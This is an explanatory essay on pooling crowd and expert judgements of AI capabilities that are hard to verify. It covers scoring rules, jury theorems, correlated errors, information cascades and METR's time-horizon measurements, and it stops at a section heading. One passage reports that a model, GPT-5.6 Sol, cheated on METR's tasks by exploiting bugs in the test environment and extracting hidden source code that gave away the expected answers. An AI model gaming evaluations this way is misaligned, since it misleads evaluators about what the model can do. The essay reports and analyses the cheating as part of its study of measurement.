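# Aggregating Crowd Judgements of Hard-to-Verify AI Capabilities

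## What is being judged, and why is it hard to check?

People often need to know what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, or how much harm it could cause, before anyone can settle the question with a test. One common response is to ask many people and pool their answers. Chatbot leaderboards pool votes, forecasting panels pool probabilities, and markets pool bets and purchases. The people who take part are a *crowd*, a large group of raters who are mostly not experts on the question. An *aggregation rule*, such as a majority vote, a median or a weighted average, combines their judgements into one.

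In a hypothetical case, a company releases an edited ten-minute video of its new AI system. The system receives a written brief for software that would take a programmer a working week to build, and at the end of the video the software runs. A hundred people who do not write software for a living watch the video and judge whether the system can finish a week-long software project unaided. Sixty answer yes, so the majority vote is yes.

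Whether the majority is right depends on the *ground truth*, the correct answer against which someone could score a judgement. Finding it here would mean giving the system many fresh week-long projects, letting it work without human help, and paying competent programmers to inspect the results. The viewers have no such results, and perhaps nobody outside the company does either. A question is *hard to verify* if its ground truth is unavailable, delayed, too costly to obtain or in dispute when somebody needs the judgement.

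### Votes, ratings, probabilities and money

A yes or no answer doesn't show whether a viewer was nearly certain or only leaning. The poll's organiser could have asked in other ways, each of which would give the pooled answers a different meaning.

In a *pairwise vote*, viewers see the work of two systems side by side and choose the better one. Pooling these votes produces a ranking of the systems and shows how often each one wins. The votes don't show whether either system met a given standard, since the better of two broken programs still wins. Winning nine votes in ten also doesn't mean that a system is nine times as capable as its rival.

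Ratings, say from 1 to 10, are less absolute than they look. Pooling them gives an average and a spread, but the average has a definite meaning only to the extent that raters agree on what a 7 is. One viewer may use it for "this works" and another for "better than I expected".

With probability forecasts, each viewer states a chance that the claim is true, and the pooled forecast is also a probability, which can be scored once the facts are known. The aggregation rule matters a good deal. Suppose the sixty viewers who said yes put the chance at 0.9 and the forty who said no put it at 0.2. The mean forecast is 0.62, which indicates mild confidence in the claim, but the median is 0.9, which is close to conviction.

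When people put money on a claim, the result is a price or a total. If viewers trade a contract that pays one dollar when the system finishes the project, the price is roughly their pooled probability that it will, with richer and bolder traders counting for more. Sales of the product, or of shares in the company, are much harder to interpret, because a buyer may think the claim is exaggerated and still find the product worth having. A survey in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the same ambiguity. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. This is evidence that the researchers value the tools highly, but it doesn't show which tasks the tools can finish alone.

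### Scoring a judgement

When the outcome does become known, the usual score for a probability is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. Suppose a viewer gives the system a 0.9 chance of finishing one project and a 0.6 chance of finishing another, and it finishes only the first. The squared differences are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the viewer's Brier score is 0.185. Answering 0.5 both times would score 0.25, and answering 1 both times would score 0.5.

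*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated viewer gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out to be true. A calibrated viewer can still be of little use. If the system finishes 40% of all projects, someone who says "40%" for every project is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish easy projects from hopeless ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to make that distinction.

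How much pooling improves a crowd's judgement depends on how its members' mistakes are related. *Independent errors* tend to go in different directions from one rater to the next, so pooling can cancel them. One viewer of the video might overrate the system because its speed impresses him, while another underrates it because a chatbot once gave her bad advice. A *shared error* is a mistake that many raters make in the same direction, so pooling does not cancel it. Suppose the editor cut two hours in which an engineer repaired the program by hand. All hundred viewers would miss the repair, and adding another thousand viewers would not correct the error.

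### Why the answer stays out of reach

The most obvious obstacle is that raters lack the expertise to judge the work. The viewers can see that the software runs, but not whether it is secure or whether another programmer could maintain it. Even an automatic test, which has more to go on than a lay viewer, may miss such things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page on which the Berkeley nonprofit tracks the abilities of leading AI systems, notes that the measured performance of AI agents drops substantially when scoring covers the work as a whole rather than only what an algorithm can check.

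Claims about danger usually concern the future. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (November 2026) collected several. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking in his personal capacity, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. The magazine treats that timeline as an outlier even among people who fear such events. Nobody could score the warning when he gave it, and waiting will only partly help, because "reasonable chance" could mean 10% or 40%. If governments act on a warning and no disaster follows, the outcome will not show whether the danger was real.

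The company selling an AI system often controls the evidence about what it can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that its AI development was going roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range for the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that speeds up the making of better AI). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, but most of the reasoning behind that number is missing from the public version of its findings. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence; Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could help competitors. METR concedes that readers must rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

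The public is still better off with such a report than with an advertisement, since METR saw the uncut material, though only by permission. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood the review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it. It also warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

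Finally, people may disagree about what is being measured. In the question put to the hundred viewers, "week-long" could mean a week for a newcomer or for someone who has worked on the same software for years. "Finish" is also unclear. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that people in ordinary workplaces may disagree afterwards about whether a task was done well. A broad score does not settle the matter either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, although two of them led Epoch's own index of capabilities.

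### A measurement by specialists: the time horizon

Specialists who can run a system themselves avoid some of these obstacles, though fewer than one might expect. The best-known attempt to answer a question like the one about the week-long project is METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It proposed the *50% time horizon*, the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

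To compute it, METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The model then attempts each task in six independent runs. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates the probability of success *p* to the human time *t*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* log *t*)))

The numbers *a* and *b* come from the model's results, and *b* is positive when longer tasks are harder. The curve crosses one half where *a* = *b* log *t*, so the 50% horizon is exp(*a*/*b*). The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the AI works, which is usually several times shorter. The AI's chance of success on a particular task of that length can also be far from 50%. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always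 succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Finding the crossing point requires both tasks the model fails and tasks it solves, and by early 2026 METR was running short of tasks that were hard enough. METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR later called any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks unreliable.

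GPT-5.6 Sol was also hard to measure because it cheated. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software harness, so the estimate depended on how METR treated those runs.

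| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

On the standard method, a week-long project of about 40 working hours is at the very edge of what the data allow, and the model would probably fail it more often than not. Transformer calculates in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that counting the cheating runs as successes gives a horizon of nearly seven working weeks. All three ways of treating these runs are flawed. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, because the model might have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. Discarding them left METR without data for several of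 the most informative long tasks. METR regarded none of the three numbers as robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that jobs worth roughly one working week of human effort are now within reach of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and some of its recent rivals. Taken at face value, that would favour the sixty viewers who said yes. However, the claim is less precise than an estimate in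 hours with an interval, and Faisal adds that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates.

Those human times are questionable in any case. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR's tasks are contrived and that its human comparison group is very small and drawn from its own peers. If so, the timings may contain a shared error. In a pseudonymous forum post, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3. The true value behind a 40-hour estimate could then be as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single value, although the post leaves one possible bias in the trend untested. The scale is also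 uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for an AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

Records of real work give lower figures. Inside OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. At those rates, agents seem far from completing a week-long project. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates derived from METR's chart are 41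 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full tenfold difference still leaves a factor of three or four, probably because real work is messier than tasks that are scored automatically.

In its update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task with no answer key or automatic score. It measured the results by pooling the opinions of its own staff. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that the staff considered none of the designs useful.

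## When is a pooled judgement more accurate than the people who give it?

In the best-known example of an accurate crowd, visitors to a livestock show in Plymouth paid sixpence each to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton described the competition in 1907. He discarded 13 defective or illegible cards, ranked the remaining 787, and found that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds. The dressed ox weighed 1,198 pounds, so the middle guess was less than 1% too high.

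Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found small errors in the published figures. The corrected figures give the ox's weight as 1,197 pounds. The mean guess was exactly right, and the median guess of 1,208 pounds was 11 pounds too high. Individual visitors did much worse, as their guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, so a typical guess was about 5% off.

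Galton's crowd guessed under favourable conditions. The visitors could see the animal, some of them were butchers and farmers, the entry fee discouraged joke guesses, and weighing the animal gave a definite answer. One success also proves little. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) argues that much of the evidence for wise crowds is anecdotal, and that a median has a built-in advantage. If the true value lies above the median, the median is closer to it than every guess below the median, so it is unremarkable for a median to be more accurate than half the crowd.

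### Majority votes

For yes-or-no questions, the basic result is the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that every voter has the same probability *p* of being right, that *p* is above one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. Then a majority is more likely to be right the larger the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. The chance that most of *n* tosses land the right way is

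P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%.

By the same arithmetic, a larger crowd helps only if its members are right more than half the time. If each of the 101 voters is right 45% of the time, the majority is right only about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 voters the figure falls below 0.1%.

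Even when some voters are better than others, the majority's accuracy still approaches certainty as the group grows, provided voters are competent on average. But adding weaker voters can make a particular group less accurate. Suppose eleven engineers, each right 80% of the time, vote on whether the AI system from the video can finish a week-long project. Their majority is right about 99% of the time. If ninety people who guess at random join the vote, they add noise, and the figure drops to about 75%. If the ninety instead share a misconception that leaves each of them right only 40% of the time, they usually outvote the engineers, and the figure drops to about 12%.

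### Averages

Averaging a set of numbers has an advantage that does not depend on luck or on competence. Suppose three viewers estimate how long a programmer would need for one part of the software in the video. They say 2, 4 and 12 hours, and the truth is 5. The mean is 6 hours, which gives a squared error of 1. The viewers' own squared errors are 9, 1 and 49, or 19.67 on average. The variance of the estimates, which is their average squared distance from their own mean, is (16 + 4 + 36)/3 = 18.67. The difference between those two figures is exactly the crowd's squared error:

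crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

The viewers' average squared error always equals the variance of their estimates plus the crowd's squared error. If *t* is the truth, *m* is the mean estimate and *x* is one viewer's estimate, then that viewer's error *x* − *t* is the sum of (*x* − *m*) and (*m* − *t*). When we square this sum and average it over the viewers, the cross term vanishes because the differences from the mean add up to zero. This leaves the average of (*x* − *m*)², which is the variance, plus (*m* − *t*)², which is the crowd's squared error.

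The mean therefore never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, and it has a smaller one whenever they disagree. In Galton's competition the mean was exactly right, so the visitors' average squared error came entirely from their disagreement. But a crowd does not necessarily beat its best member. For example, the viewer who said 4 hours did as well as the crowd of three.

More disagreement makes the crowd more accurate only if it doesn't come from worse estimates. If the third viewer had said 15 hours instead of 12, the variance would rise to 32.67, but the average individual error would rise further, to 36.67, and the crowd's squared error would go from 1 to 4. An error that everyone shares is more damaging. Suppose all three viewers had added eight hours to their estimates, giving 10, 12 and 20. They would disagree as much as before, but the mean would be 14 and its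 squared error 81, because averaging can remove only the part of the error on which people differ. A shared error therefore doesn't fit the explanation of crowd wisdom that *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) says comes first to mind, in which people's errors spread evenly around the truth and cancel.

### Errors that go together

Errors can also be related without being identical. Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two raters, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If each rater's error has variance σ², the error of the average has variance

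(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With independent raters the bracket is 1, and the variance shrinks in proportion to the size of the crowd. Otherwise the crowd is as precise as a smaller number of independent raters, and setting the two variances equal gives that *effective number*:

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Raters | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
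| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

If every pair of raters has a correlation of 0.2, a thousand raters are worth about five independent ones, and a hundred are worth nearly as many. It is an old result that dependent sources are equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) worked it out in detail for normally distributed errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to panels of AI judges and states that if every pair has the same positive correlation *r*, no panel is worth more than 1/*r* independent judges.

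*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on people's preferences between AI systems, uses the formula in reverse to calculate how many correlated raters are needed to match a given number of independent ones. At *r* = 0.2, it takes 16 raters to match four independent ones, and no number can match five. Even at a correlation of 0.01, which few surveys would detect, no number of raters can match the precision of 100 independent ones.

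The size of the correlation has to be measured, and one clear measurement comes from AI models rather than people. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine models label the same items and found an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. By the formula, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. In about half of those cases, the models wrongly identified a contradiction.

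Unanimity is much weaker evidence when advisers tend to be wrong on the same questions. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If the advisers are independent, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 20 million. If the underlying variables that determine whether each adviser is right have a correlation of 0.2, all 14 are wrong on about one question in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 66.

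The effective number of raters describes the precision of an average, and putting it straight into Condorcet's theorem can give the wrong accuracy for a majority vote. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a counterexample in which all the voters copy a single common vote on some questions and decide independently on the rest. Suppose 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and copy on 22% of questions. The correlation between any two of them is then 0.22, which makes their effective number between four and five. A majority of five independent voters with the same individual accuracy would be right 68% of the time, but a majority of the 101 is right about 90% of the time, because they vote independently on the other 78% of questions. So the accuracy of a majority depends on how the correlation arises as well as on its size.

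### When everyone sees the same evidence

People who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent. The ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but they may still have read the same witness report, learned the same way of thinking about the subject, or sat in the same hot room. Any such shared influence that misleads one voter will probably mislead others.

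Condorcet's jury theorem treats each vote as a separate signal about the truth, as if each juror had found a different clue. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) instead assume that the truth produces one body of evidence and the jurors vote on what it shows. They also assume that each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would, meaning someone who draws the best possible conclusion from it but does not know the truth. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and adding more jurors cannot raise it beyond that limit.

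The loss can be large. Suppose the evidence points to the truth on 70% of questions, and each voter reads it correctly 75% of the time. A voter is right after either reading sound evidence correctly or misreading misleading evidence, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6. These voters are individually as accurate as those in the copying example, and the correlation between them is also about 0.22. Yet a majority of 101 is right only about 70% of the time, because most voters almost always read the evidence correctly and so reach the wrong answer when it is misleading.

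Dietrich and List also ask how confident a verdict should make an onlooker. Suppose an onlooker starts at even odds on whether the system can do a week's work. If a hundred viewers were independent and each right 60% of the time, a vote of 60 to 40 in favour would raise the odds to more than 3,000 to 1. But suppose the viewers' only evidence is the company's promotional video. A capable system would produce a convincing video 95% of the time, but a skilful editor could get one out of an incapable system 60% of the time. A vote can then establish at most that the video is convincing, so the probability that the system is capable cannot rise above 0.95/(0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%, even if ten million people vote unanimously.

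Even that may be too optimistic about the crowd. An ideal observer of a promotional video would consider that companies cut out failures, and might conclude that the video shows very little. If so, viewers who take it at face value don't read the evidence correctly more than half the time, and the theorem no longer guarantees even that they will agree with the ideal observer.

Treating the shared evidence as given does not make the more optimistic theorem apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that fixing all the shared influences makes it plausible that votes are independent, but some of the resulting situations will be misleading, with each voter more likely to be wrong than right. A more modest theorem still applies. If voters meet helpful situations at least as often as equally misleading ones, larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels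 off below certainty.

### A thousand questions

Single examples such as the ox can't show how often ordinary crowds do well. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) put 1,000 questions to 1,707 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. There were 20 questions on each of 50 subjects. In 20 of the subjects the answers were numbers, such as a country's population, a product's price or the calories in a dish. In the other 30, people chose from a list, for instance to name a dog's breed or the emotion on a face. Nearly a hundred students found collections of questions and drew from them at random, which guards against picking only questions that suit crowds. However, the researchers left out questions on which nobody, or everybody, was likely to have expertise.

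The experiment produced about 510,000 answers. Participants earned 40 cents for each subject and a performance bonus of up to 20 cents. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular choice for the others. Some participants saw earlier answers before giving their own, and one way of showing those answers made the crowd's answer worse. The results below come from participants who saw no earlier answers.

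The crowd's answer was more accurate than 66% of individual answers on a typical numerical question and 60% on a typical multiple-choice question. A median beats about half of its crowd by construction, so this advantage is real but modest. But over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd outranked about 86% of participants on numerical subjects and 87% on the others. Someone who beat the crowd on one question usually did worse than it on the next, and the crowd was seldom far off.

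The crowd's lead depended on whether the subject had experts. On retail prices, where hardly anyone was consistently good, the crowd ranked 32 percentage points higher across the whole subject than on single questions. On the populations of countries, the gain was only 13 points, because some participants knew the subject and consistently beat the crowd. When a few people know much more than the rest, finding them may help more than enlarging the crowd.

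The most popular answer was correct on 72% of the multiple-choice questions, far above the 25% expected from guessing, but wrong on the other 28%. On some questions the crowd ranked below its average member, which Simoiu and colleagues attribute largely to how they ranked ties. If 30% of people answer correctly and the crowd's choice is wrong, the crowd ties with the other 70% and receives a percentile rank of about 35, although most of its members were also wrong. This method exaggerates how poorly the crowd did compared with its members, but the crowd's answer was still wrong.

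Simoiu and colleagues review earlier research in which crowds did worse. Thousands of people in a fantasy football league predicted that the favourite would win in more than 90% of games, even though a points handicap gave favourites and underdogs equal chances. In another study, some clusters of people rating engineering designs were so consistently wrong that neither averaging nor a more elaborate model of consensus seemed adequate. Judging software is more like rating designs than answering a quiz about dog breeds. None of the 50 subjects in the large experiment concerned the abilities of AI systems, so its success rates may not apply to judgements of those abilities.

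### The conditions, applied to the video

Pooling should help if crowd members have some real information, differ in what they know or how they reason, and make largely independent errors, and if the aggregation rule suits the question. The hundred viewers who voted 60 to 40 that the AI system could finish a week-long software project fall short on most of these conditions.

Viewers of a demonstration video can see that a program runs at the end, which rules out a system that produces nothing usable. But a working program chosen by its maker is weak evidence that the system can complete week-long projects in general and without help. It is quite possible that viewers are right less than half the time about impressive demonstrations, in which case a bigger audience would make the pooled judgement less accurate.

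Showing viewers different evidence would help far more than recruiting viewers of different ages, jobs and countries, who might still make similar errors because they all watched the same ten minutes of video. If the errors of any two viewers of the same video have a correlation of 0.2, a hundred people who watch one video are worth 4.8 independent raters. If they were split into five groups of twenty, each watching a video of a different project, they would be worth 20.8, provided that errors in one group are unrelated to errors in another. That condition would fail if the same company edited all five videos. It would be more plausible if outsiders chose the projects and recorded all of the work.

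If the editor cut the two hours of repairs from the video, the viewers' errors would not be independent either, even if they voted privately. Averaging many votes would cancel out their personal quirks but not the mistake they share, so it would give a very precise estimate of how convincing the video is rather than how capable the AI is.

Choosing a better aggregation rule helps with some problems. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) recommends the median for many purposes, with reservations. A few absurd answers hardly affect it. If three viewers estimated 2, 4 and 12 hours, and the third had typed 1,200 by mistake, the mean would jump from 6 hours to 402, while the median would stay at 4. A rater can also pull the mean in the direction he wants by exaggerating, but he gains nothing by doing so under the median. Nor does the median depend on an arbitrary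 choice of scale. The mean of the original three estimates is 6 hours, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives about 4.6. This second method is equivalent to taking the geometric mean, which METR uses for its task times.

Condorcet's theorem also has a version for the median. It requires each rater to be more likely than not to guess at or above the true value, and more likely than not to guess at or below it. Both conditions can hold only if raters have some chance of guessing the exact value, as they do when they guess in whole pounds or hours. The median then becomes more likely to be exactly right as more independent raters join. If raters tend to overestimate what AI systems can do, the second condition fails and the median will settle on too high a figure.

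Pooling several related judgements can also produce contradictions. Suppose one viewer thinks the system worked unaided and its program is of professional quality, a second believes only the first claim, and a third believes only the second. A majority accepts each claim, but a majority also denies that both are true. Dietrich and List prove that, for sufficiently connected questions, no rule can both avoid such contradictions and be immune to strategic misreporting if it accepts any consistent set of opinions and treats raters and answers even-handedly. An organiser should therefore decide in advance whether to pool opinions on the separate claims or only on the conclusion.

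The mean, the median and the majority cannot recover the two missing hours, because they only combine what the viewers report. More elaborate rules are designed to identify a better-informed minority, but they can only do so if one exists.

The viewers also get no feedback. Galton's competitors could find out what the ox weighed, and the participants in the large experiment saw how they ranked after each subject. A viewer of the video never learns whether the system can do what it seemed to do, and so has no reason to become more suspicious of the next video. The organiser can't discover the problem from the votes either. If sixty viewers out of a hundred vote that the system is capable, it may be capable and viewers right 60% of the time, or it may be incapable and viewers right 40% of the time. To tell these apart, somebody has to find out what the system can really do, at least in a few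 similar cases.

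## What happens when raters can see one another's judgements?

So far the hundred viewers of the demonstration video have voted in private. On leaderboards, in comment threads and on funding sites, people often see others' answers before giving their own. *Herding* means moving one's judgement towards what others have said or done, for whatever reason. It can be sensible, for example when a viewer who knows nothing about software listens to a programmer. But when all the viewers follow one another, their combined judgement can leave out evidence that some of them have.

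### How a cascade starts

In an *information cascade*, people rationally copy earlier choices, so their own choices stop revealing the evidence they hold. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) and *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) developed the idea independently.

In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, each person has separate evidence, so the example needs a small change. Suppose that after the video each viewer privately gives the AI system one small programming job. The job goes well 70% of the time if the system can finish week-long projects and 30% of the time if it can't. Before these trials, both possibilities are equally likely. The viewers then take turns saying aloud whether the system can finish such projects. Each hears every earlier answer but doesn't see the earlier trial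 results, and each wants only to be right. A viewer who finds both answers equally likely tosses a coin.

The viewer who speaks first has only her own trial as evidence, so she follows it. The next viewer can infer from her answer how her trial went. If his trial agrees with her answer, he repeats it. If his trial disagrees, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose these two both said yes, and the third viewer has just watched his own trial fail. The first yes must have come from a good trial, but the second may have come from a bad trial and a coin toss. The probability of two yeses is 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if the system is capable and 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if it is not, so the two answers favour capability by about 3.05 to 1. The third viewer's bad trial counts against capability by 7 to 3, which leaves odds of 1.31 to 1, or a 57% probability that the system is capable.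 He therefore says yes, although his own evidence points to no.

The third viewer would also have said yes after a good trial, so the fourth viewer learns nothing from his answer. Like him, she has only the first two viewers' answers to go on, so she and the remaining ninety-six viewers all say yes, whatever happened in their own trials.

### How often the cascade is wrong

If the two opening answers disagree, they cancel exactly and the third viewer is in the same position as the first. We can therefore treat the viewers as a series of pairs. Let *p* be the accuracy of a trial, and suppose that the system is capable. Each pair that speaks before a cascade has started produces one of three results:

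- two yeses, which start a correct cascade, with probability *p*(1 + *p*)/2
- two noes, which start a wrong one, with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*)/2
- one of each, which leaves the question open for the next pair, with probability *p*(1 − *p*)

A wrong cascade can start with the first pair, or with the second if the first pair split, and so on. Adding up these chances means dividing the probability of two noes by the probability that a pair settles the matter, 1 − *p*(1 − *p*):

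P(wrong cascade) = (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]

With *p* = 0.7, the chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195/0.79, or about 25%, and by symmetry it is the same if the system is incapable. The chance that no cascade has begun after ten viewers is 0.21⁵, or about 0.04%.

If 101 viewers with the same trials had voted in private, their majority would be wrong about 0.001% of the time. Even three private voters would do better than the whole sequence.

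| Accuracy of each trial | One viewer wrong | Sequence settles on the wrong answer | Majority of three private votes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 36.8% | 35.2% |
| 70% | 30% | 24.7% | 21.6% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.3% | 10.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% | 2.8% |

If all hundred viewers in a cascade say yes, someone who treats their answers as independent would calculate odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1 that the system is capable. The correct odds are about 3 to 1, because only the first two answers carried any information.

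In Banerjee's best-known example, a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. They all know that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes there. The second person infers the first person's tip from that choice. It cancels out her own tip for B, so she relies on the 51% chance and also goes to A. She would have gone to A with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end up at A. If she had followed her own tip, the third person and everyone after him would have gone to B. Her choice was the best she could make for herself, but it harmed the people behind her, and Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

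### Why one test can overturn a cascade

Because a cascade rests on so little evidence, a small amount of new evidence can undo it. Suppose ninety-eight viewers have followed the first two in saying yes, and an outside laboratory then publishes a test that the system failed. The test, like a viewer's trial, is right 70% of the time. This result reduces the odds in favour of the system from 3.05 to 1.31. A newcomer whose own trial goes badly now calculates odds of 0.56 and says no, while one whose trial goes well still says yes, so answers depend on trials again. If the next two newcomers both say no, a cascade begins in the opposite direction.

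This calculation would be the same with a million followers as with ninety-eight. With these numbers, any published test that is right more than about 57% of the time would make people use their own evidence again, so the test could even be less accurate than a single viewer's trial.

Bikhchandani and colleagues simulated sequences of 1,000 people whose signals were right 75% of the time. Without public evidence, 81% of sequences ended in the correct cascade. An average of one public release of evidence per sequence raised this to 86%, and ten raised it to 98%. But weak evidence published before anyone has chosen can leave some people worse off, because the earliest people may then stop revealing what they know.

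Expertise can also help or hurt the crowd, depending on when the expert speaks. Suppose one of the viewers is a programmer whose trial is right 80% of the time. If she speaks first, every later viewer defers to her, whatever their own trials show, and the crowd is exactly as accurate as she is. If she speaks late, a bad trial is enough to make her contradict a cascade of yeses, which gives later viewers new information. The crowd would therefore do better if its best-informed members spoke last. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this order is unlikely to arise by itself, since well-informed people lose least by deciding early.

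Cascades of this kind also depend on coarse answers. If viewers stated probabilities, the first would say 70% after a good trial. The second would say 84% if her own trial went well and 50% if it went badly, so everyone could work out what she had seen. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the correct one.

### Copying, conforming and double counting

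Raters may also answer unanimously because they dislike standing out or because others punish dissent. A rater who thinks the system is a fraud may still say yes in front of ninety-nine enthusiastic colleagues. This pressure usually grows with the size of the majority, whereas a cascade is no stronger after a thousand followers than after one. A new test may change a conformist's private opinion without changing their public answer. A secret ballot would reveal that opinion, but it would not change the answer of someone who had already heard the earlier answers and sincerely believed them.

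Double counting is a mistake in reasoning rather than a social motive. Suppose a viewer hears from five friends that the system is capable, and all five got the idea from the same article, which is right 70% of the time. If she treats their opinions as independent, she multiplies five odds of 7 to 3 together and gets about 69 to 1, or nearly 99%, when the evidence supports only 70%. The rational viewers in a cascade avoid this error because they know which answers carried information, but real people often have no way of knowing this.

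### Cascades in the laboratory

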